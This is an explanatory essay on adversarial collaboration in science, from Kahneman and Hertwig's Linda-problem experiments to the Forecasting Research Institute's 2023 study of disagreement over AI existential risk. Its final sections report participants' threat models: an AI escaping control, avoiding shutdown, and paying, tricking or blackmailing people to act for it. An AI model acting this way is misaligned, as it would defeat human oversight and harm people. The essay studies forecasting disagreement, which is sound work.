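# Adversarial collaboration, from Kahneman to the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk

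## The 2001 paper that set out the method

Adversarial collaboration is joint research by people who disagree. The opponents agree in advance on tests of their dispute, run them together and publish the results under all their names. They often bring in a neutral arbiter to coordinate the work, settle procedural disputes and hold the data. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman set out the method and tried it on a dispute of their own. Other psychologists have since used it, and in 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute applied it to a dispute about whether AI could destroy humanity.

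Scientists usually argue in print, through a critique, a reply and a rejoinder. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, Kahneman called this "angry science" and thought it a terrible way to make progress. Critics tend to pick the other side's weakest argument, refute a caricature of it and declare victory, and almost nobody concedes anything. His example was Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist who had published his first critique of Kahneman's work 37 years before the lecture and, Kahneman said, was still criticizing it.

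By 1996 that exchange had turned into a dispute over what Gigerenzer had claimed. Kahneman and his co-author Amos Tversky had answered his criticisms. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) replied that they had wrongly described him as claiming that mental errors vanish whenever a question asks for frequencies instead of probabilities. He said he had built and tested models of when frequency judgments are valid and when they are not. Ralph Hertwig, Kahneman's opponent in the 2001 paper, was Gigerenzer's student and frequent collaborator, so the new project took up part of the same dispute.

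### The Linda problem

The dispute was about a short character sketch in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a student, she studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants had to judge whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

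Most people choose the second. According to Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), 85% of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents did so in one version of the problem. This answer breaks the conjunction rule of probability, under which P(A and B) can never exceed P(A). Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so if 5 women in 100 are bank tellers, at most 5 are feminist bank tellers. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction effect.

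Tversky and Kahneman argued that people answer an easier question instead, judging how closely Linda resembles the typical member of each group. This shortcut is known as the representativeness heuristic. When the researchers asked 88 students only about resemblance, 85% ranked "feminist" first, "feminist bank teller" next and "bank teller" last. That ranking is a sensible judgment of resemblance and becomes an error only when people use it to judge probability.

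Some versions of the question ask for a count, such as "Of 100 people like Linda, how many are bank tellers?" When the same person estimates both the bank tellers and the feminist bank tellers this way, the effect shrinks or disappears. Kahneman and Tversky thought this was because people who see both items notice that one group contains the other. So in 1996 they gave the two items to separate groups of students and compared the averages, and the effect came back.

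Hertwig suspected that the apparent error came from the word "and". In probability theory, "A and B" means only the people who are both, but in ordinary English it can also mean everyone who is either or both. "We invited friends and colleagues", for example, does not mean that every guest was both. Anyone who read "bank tellers and active feminists" that way could give a bigger number than for bank tellers alone without making an error.

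In 1997 he tested this on students in Munich, with 30 in each group, by asking them to estimate how many of 1,000 women fit each description. On average, they estimated 132 bank tellers and 337 "bank tellers and active feminists". The effect disappeared with the phrase "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", which is hard to read as "either or both" and received an average estimate of 125. Of the students who judged the "and" phrase, 30% asked, unprompted, which meaning the experimenter intended.

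Kahneman conceded that "and" can be ambiguous, but he did not believe that his own participants had read it as "either or both". He also thought that "who are" cued the answer by pushing people towards the overlap. Hertwig then offered a third wording, "bank tellers and are feminists", which he expected to remove the ambiguity and therefore the effect. Kahneman accepted the wording but predicted that the effect would remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data.

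### Three experiments

Each participant judged only one of the critical items, so every comparison below is between groups. The experiments differed mainly in the filler items, the extra categories that participants estimated alongside the critical item.

| Average estimate for Linda, out of 100 | Experiment 1: one filler | Experiment 2: no filler | Experiment 3: five fillers, ranking first |
|---|---|---|---|
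| Feminists | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Experiment 1 had about 108 Ohio State University students in each group. They also estimated how many women like Linda were high school teachers. Kahneman's prediction held. "And are" produced as large an effect as "and". Even "who are", the wording that had removed the effect in Munich, produced one, and so did "feminist bank tellers" (32.3), which has no "and" to misread.

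A second sketch complicated this result. James is a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, and participants estimated how many people like him were artists, Republicans or both. The sketch produced no effect with any wording. Mellers and colleagues offered two reasons after the fact. The students saw little difference between the two categories for James (41.0 for artists and 28.9 for Republicans, a gap of 12 points compared with 33 for Linda), which left little room for an effect. Mellers and colleagues also suspected that the filler category, "unemployed", had interfered, since it had drawn a higher estimate than either of the others.

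Under the agreed rules, each side could now propose one more study. Hertwig asked for a version with no fillers, and Mellers ran it with about 96 students per group. This time his prediction came true. "And" still produced the effect, but "and are" did not, with estimates of 21.8 against 21.4 for bank tellers alone. Kahneman called the result "a complete surprise."

Kahneman suspected that people think analytically about an item they see in isolation, but go back to judging by resemblance when they have something to compare it with. His own follow-up, Experiment 3, therefore included five fillers, and participants ranked all six categories before estimating any of them. With about 40 students per group at Berkeley, the conjunction effect returned for both "and" and "and are", and for both Linda and James.

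Nobody had forecast the whole pattern, in which the two wordings behaved alike with fillers and differently without them. Both sides agreed that this was partly because fillers encourage comparison. About two thirds of participants in Experiment 1 made their two answers add up to 100, although nobody had told them to, compared with only a third in Munich. The effect was more common among people whose answers added up to 100, which may be why "who are" produced it in Ohio and not in Germany. But among the Ohio participants whose answers did not add up to 100, the effect vanished for the ambiguous "and" and persisted for "and are", which fits badly with Hertwig's theory.

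Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect and had mattered less in Experiments 1 and 3, but he still thought it explained Experiment 2 well. He also distrusted comparisons between separate groups. He argued that the effect had reappeared in Experiment 3 because the fillers lowered the baseline. The estimate for plain bank tellers fell from 21.4 in Experiment 2 to 14.3 in Experiment 3, while the estimate for "and are" barely changed (21.8 to 22.8). He concluded that an experimenter who chooses the right fillers can make the effect appear or disappear.

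Kahneman conceded that the experiments had found conditions in which people override the representativeness heuristic, but he did not change his view on the original question. He argued that Experiments 1 and 3 had "conclusively rejected" the ambiguity theory, and he saw no reason to think people had misread "and" in Experiment 2 if they hadn't in the other two. He thought people who saw a single item had enough spare attention to notice what "and are" implies, though he admitted that he had arrived at this explanation after seeing the data.

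The design does not rule out either man's explanation. Experiment 3 changed the number of fillers, added a ranking task and moved to a different university at the same time, so it cannot show which change brought the effect back.

### The protocol

Kahneman had drafted rules for this kind of project before, and he had used the approach in the 1990s in a friendlier dispute about regret. The three revised the rules in the light of their own mishaps and published them as eight suggestions. In plain words:

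1. Before writing a critique of someone's work, consider proposing joint research. If the two sides are far apart in theory or in laboratory practice, ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter.
2. Agree on a first study. Each side names results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and says how it would interpret results that went against it. The arbiter records these predictions.
3. If the sides disagree about unpublished data, repeat that work as part of the first study.
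4. Accept beforehand that the first study will settle nothing. Each side may then propose one additional experiment.
5. Commit to a single article with everyone as an author. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the agreed conclusions. Opponents who still disagree write separate discussions, to a fixed length.
6. The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with one side if the other pulls out. The article then has to report what happened.
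7. Work fast and to deadlines, because delay breeds ill feeling.
8. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish, and someone should warn the editors that demands for major revisions may be impossible to meet.

The second and fourth rules deal with hindsight. Kahneman had experienced it some 40 years before his lecture, when he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment whose expected result, she agreed, would contradict her theory. When the result came in as he had predicted, she would explain within minutes why it fitted her view after all. He did the same when she tested his view. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit". Before the result, a person can escape the prediction only by inventing a change to the theory, so it is easier to concede provisionally. Once the result is known, it is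 much easier to reason backwards from it.

Written predictions cannot stop people from doing this, but they do stop people from misremembering what they expected. Kahneman recalled that his project with Hertwig had needed a great deal of note-taking for that reason. The extra experiment makes hindsight useful, since a side that dislikes a result has to turn its excuse into a test. Joint authorship and the arbiter's control of the data protect against the loser walking away and the work never being published. The Hertwig project took a long time and was sometimes "quite unpleasant", in Kahneman's words, because both men wanted to win and neither fully trusted the other, but they stayed on cordial terms afterwards.

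The three proposed to judge an adversarial collaboration by whether it produces surprising results, insightful discussion and testable hypotheses about what remains open. They did not require agreement, and wrote that they still disagreed, as they had at the start. Their project met this standard, because Experiment 2 had a surprising result and Kahneman drew new predictions from it, for instance that the effect with "and are" should return if participants have to do the task under a mild mental load. He also suggested asking people to mark on a Venn diagram what they take "and" to mean. This was the most direct test of the original dispute, and nobody had yet run it in the project. The standard is lenient, though, because a project can meet it and leave readers no surer who was right.

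### An earlier case and a later check

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman had presented their method as new, but they withdrew that claim four months later in *Erratum* (2001), a note in the same journal. The psychologist Edwin Locke had written to tell them that he had mediated a similar project in the 1980s, and they apologised to him and his two co-authors for missing it.

Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke published the earlier paper, *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists*, in 1988. Latham and Erez studied what happens when people help to set their own goals at work. Erez had found that taking part made people more committed to a goal and improved their performance, while Latham had found that it made little difference compared with assigning the goal.

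With Locke in the room, Latham and Erez went through each other's studies looking for differences in procedure. Christopher Castille writes in *It was science at its best*, a retrospective for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, that the published articles had left out some of these differences. Participants in Latham's studies got friendly instructions that thanked them for coming and described the goal as difficult but attainable, while those in Erez's were told briefly what score to reach.

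Four jointly designed experiments showed that the results conflicted mainly because of how the experimenters presented assigned goals. An assigned goal worked as well as one that participants had helped set if the experimenter both stated it and tried to persuade people to accept it. Four smaller differences in procedure also contributed, including how hard the goals were and whether people had set their own goals beforehand. This dispute came much closer to being resolved than the one about Linda, probably because Latham and Erez were explaining a conflict between two sets of data, and the cause turned out to be procedures they could vary. Hertwig and Kahneman could look at the same averages and still disagree about how people were thinking.

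Twenty years after the Linda experiments, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) checked them in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They recruited 1,032 people online, about 250 per group, and registered their predictions in advance. They left out the fillers, as in Experiment 2, where Hertwig's wording had removed the effect.

This time, the "and are" wording did not remove the error. The average estimate for Linda was 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 for bank tellers "and" feminists, and 19.6 with "and are". A Bayesian analysis favoured no difference between the two wordings over the difference Hertwig had predicted by about 13 to 1. Chandrashekar and colleagues took this as support for Kahneman, and it does support him on the meaning of "and". But it also weakens the explanation he had based on Experiment 2, that people who see one item alone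 think carefully enough to avoid the error when the wording is "and are". Here people saw one item alone and made the error anyway. The surprising result both men had tried to explain may have been a fluke of a smaller sample, although the online participants also differed from Ohio students in ways that could matter.

The James sketch again produced no effect. Participants estimated 18.4 Republicans, against 15.2 and 15.6 for the two combined wordings. The replicators suggested that his sketch does not call an artist to mind as strongly as Linda's does a feminist. The figures from both papers fit that explanation fairly well. In the two experiments where James produced an effect, participants' estimates for artists and Republicans differed by 25 and 34 points. The gap was 12 points in Experiment 1 and 18 in the replication.

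## How the method spread and what its critics say

Adversarial collaboration spread slowly. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports a search in spring 2022 that found only 18 projects. The oldest was Latham and Erez's work on goal setting. One of the 18 broke down, and its two sides published separately. The search probably missed others that were never published.

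### Kahneman's later collaborations

Kahneman took part in several adversarial collaborations. One, with a group of British economists, concerned loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. It ended as untidily as his project with Hertwig. In his Edge lecture, Kahneman said that all three of his experimental collaborations had produced messy results, and that both sides had made wrong predictions every time. This disappointed him at first, but he came to think it was a good sign. Theorists tend to choose experiments that favour their own theory, often without noticing, while an opponent pushes for experiments that might contradict it.

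Kahneman found his work with Gary Klein the most satisfying. Klein led a community of applied psychologists who admired expert intuition and mostly rejected Kahneman's research on its failings. Both men had good evidence, since intuition is sometimes superb and sometimes badly wrong. Kahneman therefore proposed that they work out when to trust it. They ran no experiments. The discussion took six or seven years, and colleagues on both sides objected to it. In their 2009 article, subtitled "A Failure to Disagree", they concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the field is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has had long practice in it with prompt feedback.

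They agreed on little beyond these conditions. Klein still admired experts, and Kahneman remained skeptical of them. Kahneman noticed that they even laughed at different things, with Klein enjoying stories of bureaucratic rules causing stupid mistakes and Kahneman preferring ones about smug experts failing embarrassingly.

Kahneman's last well-known collaboration was about whether happiness keeps rising with income. In 2010 he had reported that it levels off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. In 2021 the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. The two reanalyzed the data with Mellers as arbiter and published their results in 2023. According to American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals*, they found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy 20% of people. Their earlier results had conflicted because of standard assumptions each man had made in his analysis.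 Kahneman's survey questions, for example, did not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones, so they mainly measured changes in unhappiness.

This dispute ended about as cleanly as Latham and Erez's, probably because these opponents could also trace the conflict to something specific they had done differently.

### A test of two theories of consciousness

The largest projects so far concern consciousness. The Templeton Foundation was spending $20 million on five of them when Kahneman gave his lecture, which Edge released as a podcast in February 2022. Neutral laboratories collected the data. The theorists had to promise to take unwelcome results seriously, but Kahneman predicted that they would break that promise.

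The Cogitate Consortium published the results of one of these projects, a comparison of two theories of consciousness, in *Nature* in 2025. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how far the parts of a system work as a whole, and its supporters expected areas at the back of the brain to stay synchronized for as long as a person saw an image. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely through a network that includes the prefrontal cortex. Its supporters expected a burst of activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished.

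The consortium showed 256 people images for varying lengths of time and recorded their brain activity with three techniques. Areas at the back of the brain stayed active while the image lasted, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchrony. The prefrontal cortex carried some information about what people were seeing, but less than the workspace theory implied, and the second burst was mostly missing. Both theories had therefore failed an important test that their supporters had approved in advance, but neither camp gave up its theory.

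### The Pennsylvania project

Most collaborations began because two rivals happened to be willing. Cory Clark, a behavioral scientist, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his forecasting tournaments, met in January 2021 on a panel about political bias in psychology. They afterwards started the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania to organise such collaborations. *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off* (Berger, 2022) reports that by July 2022 the project was running 10 studies with several dozen researchers from about 30 institutions. Tetlock later applied the approach to forecasting as a co-author of the 2023 study of AI risk.

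Like Kahneman, Clark has both sides agree beforehand on which result would change their views. One early project tested whether people judge evidence by what they want to believe. In the first study, each side was partly right. Participants rated unwelcome information lower overall than information they had no stake in, but they were equally sensitive to the quality of both.

The project also funded a test of an old claim in political psychology, that conservatives think more rigidly than liberals. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought together supporters of three views: that conservatives are more rigid, that left and right are about equally rigid, and that people at both extremes are the most rigid.

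They first had to agree on what rigidity is. They listed 44 ways of measuring it and threw out any that one of them thought flawed or biased. The only one left was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. They then tested political statements on about 2,000 people to find pairs that were fair to both sides. One pair was that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors.

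Across two preregistered studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting them and rated them again. In the first study, liberals moved towards the evidence by 20.4 points on average and conservatives by 17.7. In the second, the figures were 14.7 and 12.8. In the combined data, people who rated themselves one standard deviation more conservative moved 0.6 to 1.0 points less on average. Those who rated themselves one standard deviation more extreme, in either direction, moved 1.0 to 1.5 points less.

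All the opponents accepted these numbers but disagreed about what they meant. Supporters of the first view could point to a consistent difference under a strict test, and supporters of the second to a difference close to zero. The two sides had deliberately not settled beforehand how large an effect would have to be to count. That left room for an argument over interpretation, which Kahneman's protocol is meant to prevent by having each side state what would change its mind. The study is still useful to an outsider because earlier researchers had reported much larger differences, and Bowes and colleagues suspect that some of them had used measures with political content built in.

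### A collaboration assisted by AI

In June 2026 Mellers returned to the method with help from large language models. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, examines a dispute over how people estimate the size of minorities.

Rasha Kardosh, Asael Sklar, Ran Hassin and others had shown people displays of Black and white faces. People overestimate the share of whichever group is rarer, as they do with coloured marbles. But white American participants overestimated a 25% share of Black faces more than a 25% share of white faces. Kardosh's team concluded that groups that are minorities in society stand out more.

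Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) offered a simpler explanation in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*. The faces had appeared on a white background, which makes darker faces easier to see. Gayet's team repeated the experiment with white and black backgrounds, and the difference depended on the background. They got the same pattern with light and dark grey discs, which belong to no social group. Kardosh's team ran their own replication and maintained their position. In February 2026, Kardosh and Sklar still cited the difference as evidence in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, this time against a third group of researchers.

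For the joint project, the language models extracted and organised the competing claims, which helped the team find the central disagreements. The models also drafted experiments, which the human researchers refined into two preregistered studies that varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnicity of the participants' own communities. This design separates the two explanations well. Where participants live should make no difference if brightness alone explains the overestimation, but if social experience matters, the group they overestimate most should depend on who is in the minority around them.

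People exaggerated the share of the rarer faces in general, and did so more when those faces belonged to a minority in their own community. This supports Kardosh's side on the main question, but does not rule out an effect of brightness. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer together in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

Mellers and colleagues did not compare their project with one that worked without AI, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the AI. They present the project as an illustration of what the tools can do. The change in the opponents' confidence reflects the whole collaboration, including people's work on the designs. The AI most plausibly helped by making it easier to start, since someone has to turn years of replies and rejoinders into a list of claims that both sides recognise. Mellers and colleagues also suggest that an AI can act as an impartial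 observer and make the process seem fairer.

*Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026), a blog post critical of the method, proposes expanding AI's role to declaring a winner, because the human opponents so often end by calling for more research. In the minority-salience project, the two camps still judged the results themselves.

### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism is that opponents seldom change their minds. Kahneman agreed, saying in the lecture that, to a first approximation, "people simply don't change their minds about anything that matters." He included himself. He had devoted a chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* to experiments on priming, in which small cues supposedly change behaviour, and he retracted it when the experiments failed to replicate. Yet he could not name one important opinion he had given up as a result.

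A survey by Isch and colleagues found similar results. The 29 respondents had worked on 13 projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough.

Kahneman replied that science can advance without converting the adversaries, because everyone else is watching. The priming researchers never conceded, but students learned not to stake their careers on priming. He seems right when the result is clear, as it was for income and happiness. His point helps less when the opponents disagree about what the result means, since outsiders must then decide for themselves. An arbiter in the survey offered another explanation, that the results so far had not justified a complete change of mind and that both sides had usually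 exaggerated. The minority-salience project suggests that views do change when a test clearly distinguishes two explanations, though it is only one case.

A harder problem is that a prediction never follows from a theory alone. It also depends on assumptions about the participants and the measurements, and a researcher whose prediction fails can blame one of those instead of the theory. A defender of the workspace theory could say that people in the consciousness experiment paid too little attention to the moment when an image vanished. Such excuses are sometimes correct, so banning them would be a mistake.

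Adversarial collaboration can make opponents test their claims. Before the project with Hertwig, Kahneman had argued that people feel more regret about things they did than about things they failed to do. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found that old people dwell more on what they had not done. Kahneman answered that such regret is wistful, not intense. The three tested his answer together and found that this kind of regret is mostly wistful but can also be intense, so neither side had been quite right. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo has argued that a claim earns acceptance by surviving tests that were likely to expose its flaws. In *severity and adversarial collaborations*, Mayo quotes supporters of the method who say that each side has a strong motive to test the other's predictions severely. That motive works best when the opponents list the other assumptions their predictions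 depend on before they see the data.

Some scientists never take part, and Isch and colleagues suspect that those who doubt their own theories are especially likely to stay away. When the researchers sent a survey to 87 participants, nobody who had started a collaboration without finishing it replied. Kahneman proposed an adversarial collaboration to two former friends who had attacked his work, but was refused. One of them thought a controversy would be more interesting, though they later agreed to write a joint article. Participants are not always friends, however. Some survey respondents had not known their opponents beforehand, and Kahneman and Hertwig finished their project without fully trusting each other. Isch and colleagues suggest having journals organise the projects, and recruiting a theory's less committed supporters when its leading defenders refuse. The leading defenders can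 then say that the wrong people represented them.

Critics and supporters agree that the work is slow. Most participants in the survey found it harder than their other projects, largely because they had to argue over every choice of method. But 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, nine of them only under particular conditions, and most thought the result was better than their usual work. The work should also be compared with the alternative, which for Kahneman and Gigerenzer was decades of argument in print. Even so, the time and effort required limit how far the method can spread. In a thread that Lee Jussim reproduces in *Adversarial Collaborations*, Clark points to a list of 60 debates that she and her colleagues think would benefit from the method, and calls the list a drop in the bucket. Isch and colleagues recommend the method only for selected disputes with a well-defined disagreement.

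Finally, the arbiter may favour one side. Clark leads the project that funded the study of political rigidity, co-authored the study, and had already published work supporting the view that left and right are equally rigid. The team therefore gave all the data analysis to a colleague who had no part in the design and had not led a paper for any of the three views. In another project, an arbiter analysed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which condition was which. These safeguards are stronger than trust in one person's fairness, but they protect the analysis from bias more than the choice of question. The survey has the same weakness, since Tetlock and Clark helped write it and were assessing a method they promote.

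Tetlock has his own doubts about using the method in disputes with high political stakes. He told Berger that science stops being science when the two sides demand different standards of proof because each fears a different kind of error. One side may worry more about missing a real danger, and the other about raising a false alarm. He called such a preference a moral commitment and said he did not know how an experiment could settle it.

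## The 2023 study of AI risk and how little opinions moved

The 2023 study grew out of a forecasting tournament. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Rose Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, counts 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, and 89 were experts, many of them on a particular risk. One of the organisers said in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that politicians who debate such risks rely on some estimate of how big they are, but hardly anyone states it. The tournament was meant to make those estimates explicit.

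The experts gave higher chances of extinction than the superforecasters for every cause, and the gap was widest for AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years. They discussed their forecasts for four months, with rewards for persuasive arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

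Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggested that opinions moved little because participants may have looked for support for what they already thought instead of weighing the evidence impartially. They expected this tendency to be stronger on questions whose answers will come too late for forecasters to be embarrassed by a mistake. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

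*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the 2024 report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues on the follow-up study, quotes several critics who thought the two sides had not engaged enough. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them with a dozen other questions to consider. Peter McCluskey, who took part, had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird wrote that discussion had declined as the tournament went on.

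### Eight weeks of discussion

The institute ran the follow-up in April and May 2023, partly to test these criticisms. It recruited 11 skeptics from the XPT (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. It then found 11 people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%, largely through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and through the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken AI risk seriously. The members of this concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well.

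The skeptics began with a reading list chosen by Open Philanthropy staff. Its main item was *Most Important Century*, an essay series by the foundation's co-founder Holden Karnofsky. Most skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other camp. The two summarized each other's views, then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers they expected to change their forecasts. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls. They also started discussions on an online forum and stepped in a few times when people became combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

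Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study counted any of three outcomes:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- World GDP stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years, beginning before 2100.
- The human population stays below 1 million for at least a million years, beginning before 2100.

This definition is narrow. If AI systems seized control of the world but left a few million people alive in a growing economy, many people who worry about AI would say humanity had lost its future, but that outcome would not count in the forecast.

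| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned group, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said they had done so because governments and the public were reacting to AI more seriously than they had expected. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the reaction unfolded while the study was running. A fourth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, so may not have been any less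 worried. A fifth had learned more, possibly from the discussion, about how often other species died out after humans appeared. The sixth gave no reason.

Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error, which is why their median rose slightly while their mean fell. So some individuals changed their minds. About a third of respondents to the survey by Isch and colleagues said the same had happened in their own collaborations. But there is little sign that either camp persuaded the other.

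The narrow definition of existential catastrophe was not the main reason for the gap. The institute also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The skeptics thought this about ten times as likely as an existential catastrophe, but their median was still only 1%, compared with 32% for the concerned group.

### Whether they understood each other

At the end, the institute asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side. The two camps' lists matched fairly well. Both reported that skeptics think that extinction would take many separate failures, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Both also reported that the concerned group finds progress alarmingly fast and thinks nobody knows how to give AI systems safe goals. Skeptics could even explain instrumental convergence, the idea that capable agents with very different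 goals tend to adopt the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.

The skeptics' version of the concerned group's case left out an important argument from that group's own list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. A reader of the summary that the Forecasting Research Institute posted online noticed the omission. The concerned group wrote less than the skeptics did about whether an AI would have any reason to harm people. The researchers judged for themselves how well the lists matched and did not directly ask participants whether their opponents had understood them, but some participants volunteered that the other side had not.

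Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right. The study does answer the criticism that superforecasters had never properly heard the case for AI risk, since the participating superforecasters spent about two weeks of working time on it.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. They fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

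People new to the subject also seem easier to persuade. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard. The speaker was Nate Soares, a co-author of the study, who was presenting his book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The audience had chosen to come and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, but the result suggests that arguments persuade people most the first time they hear them. The skeptics in the 2023 study were not new to the subject, having already spent four months in the XPT.

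### Different time scales

Both camps expected very capable AI. The skeptics gave a median 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically important areas. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom said never. Some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad.

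The skeptics expected centuries of delay for several reasons. Self-driving cars had shown how long the last few difficult tasks can take. Robots lagged far behind software, and an AI would need physical abilities to control physical resources. Companies might also find powerful AI too expensive to use widely, or societies might decide against it. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Concerned participants replied that an AI could pay, trick or blackmail people into acting for it. They also expected human-level AI to speed up AI research, so useful AI might soon become dangerous.

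At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider group of bad outcomes. These were human extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| Median chance that AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
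| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns need not add up to 100%. The last row implies that the concerned group sees a 40% chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years, and the skeptics a 30% chance. On this evidence, the two groups differ more about when AI will do serious harm than about whether it will.

That agreement is weaker than it looks, because people can reach similar totals while fearing very different outcomes. The skeptics' median for a collapse in well-being caused by people misusing AI before 2100 was 4%, higher than the concerned group's 2%. For an AI deliberately causing extinction before 2100, the skeptics' median was 0.02% and the concerned group's was 12%. No one has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years, and most evidence about forecasting skill comes from questions about politics that resolve within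 two years.

The camps also disagreed about what goals an AI would have. Skeptics thought that only a few of the many possible goals would lead it to kill everyone. One, called Blake in the report, asked who would bother to hunt down every cockroach. Others expected AI trained on human writing to pick up human values, and pointed out that violence brings losses and risks even for the attacker. Concerned participants answered that an AI could wipe out humans without hating them. Humans could die out because it used up the resources they live on, much as people have taken over the habitats of other animals. It might also remove humans because they could interfere. And a goal that looked safe in training might turn out to be a different goal in new situations.

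### Different ideas of good evidence

Underneath these disputes, Rosenberg and colleagues found a difference over how to reason about the future at all.

The skeptics begin with how often confident predictions of upheaval fail. They argue that AI could cause extinction by 2100 only if people built a superhuman AI, it acquired dangerous goals and escaped control, governments and companies failed to stop it, and it then reached people in the most remote places on Earth. Technologies usually spread slowly, and societies react when they see danger. Theories about complex systems also tend to go wrong in unforeseen ways. Blake told an opponent that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". The skeptics therefore do not treat a plausible story about a catastrophe as evidence that it is likely.

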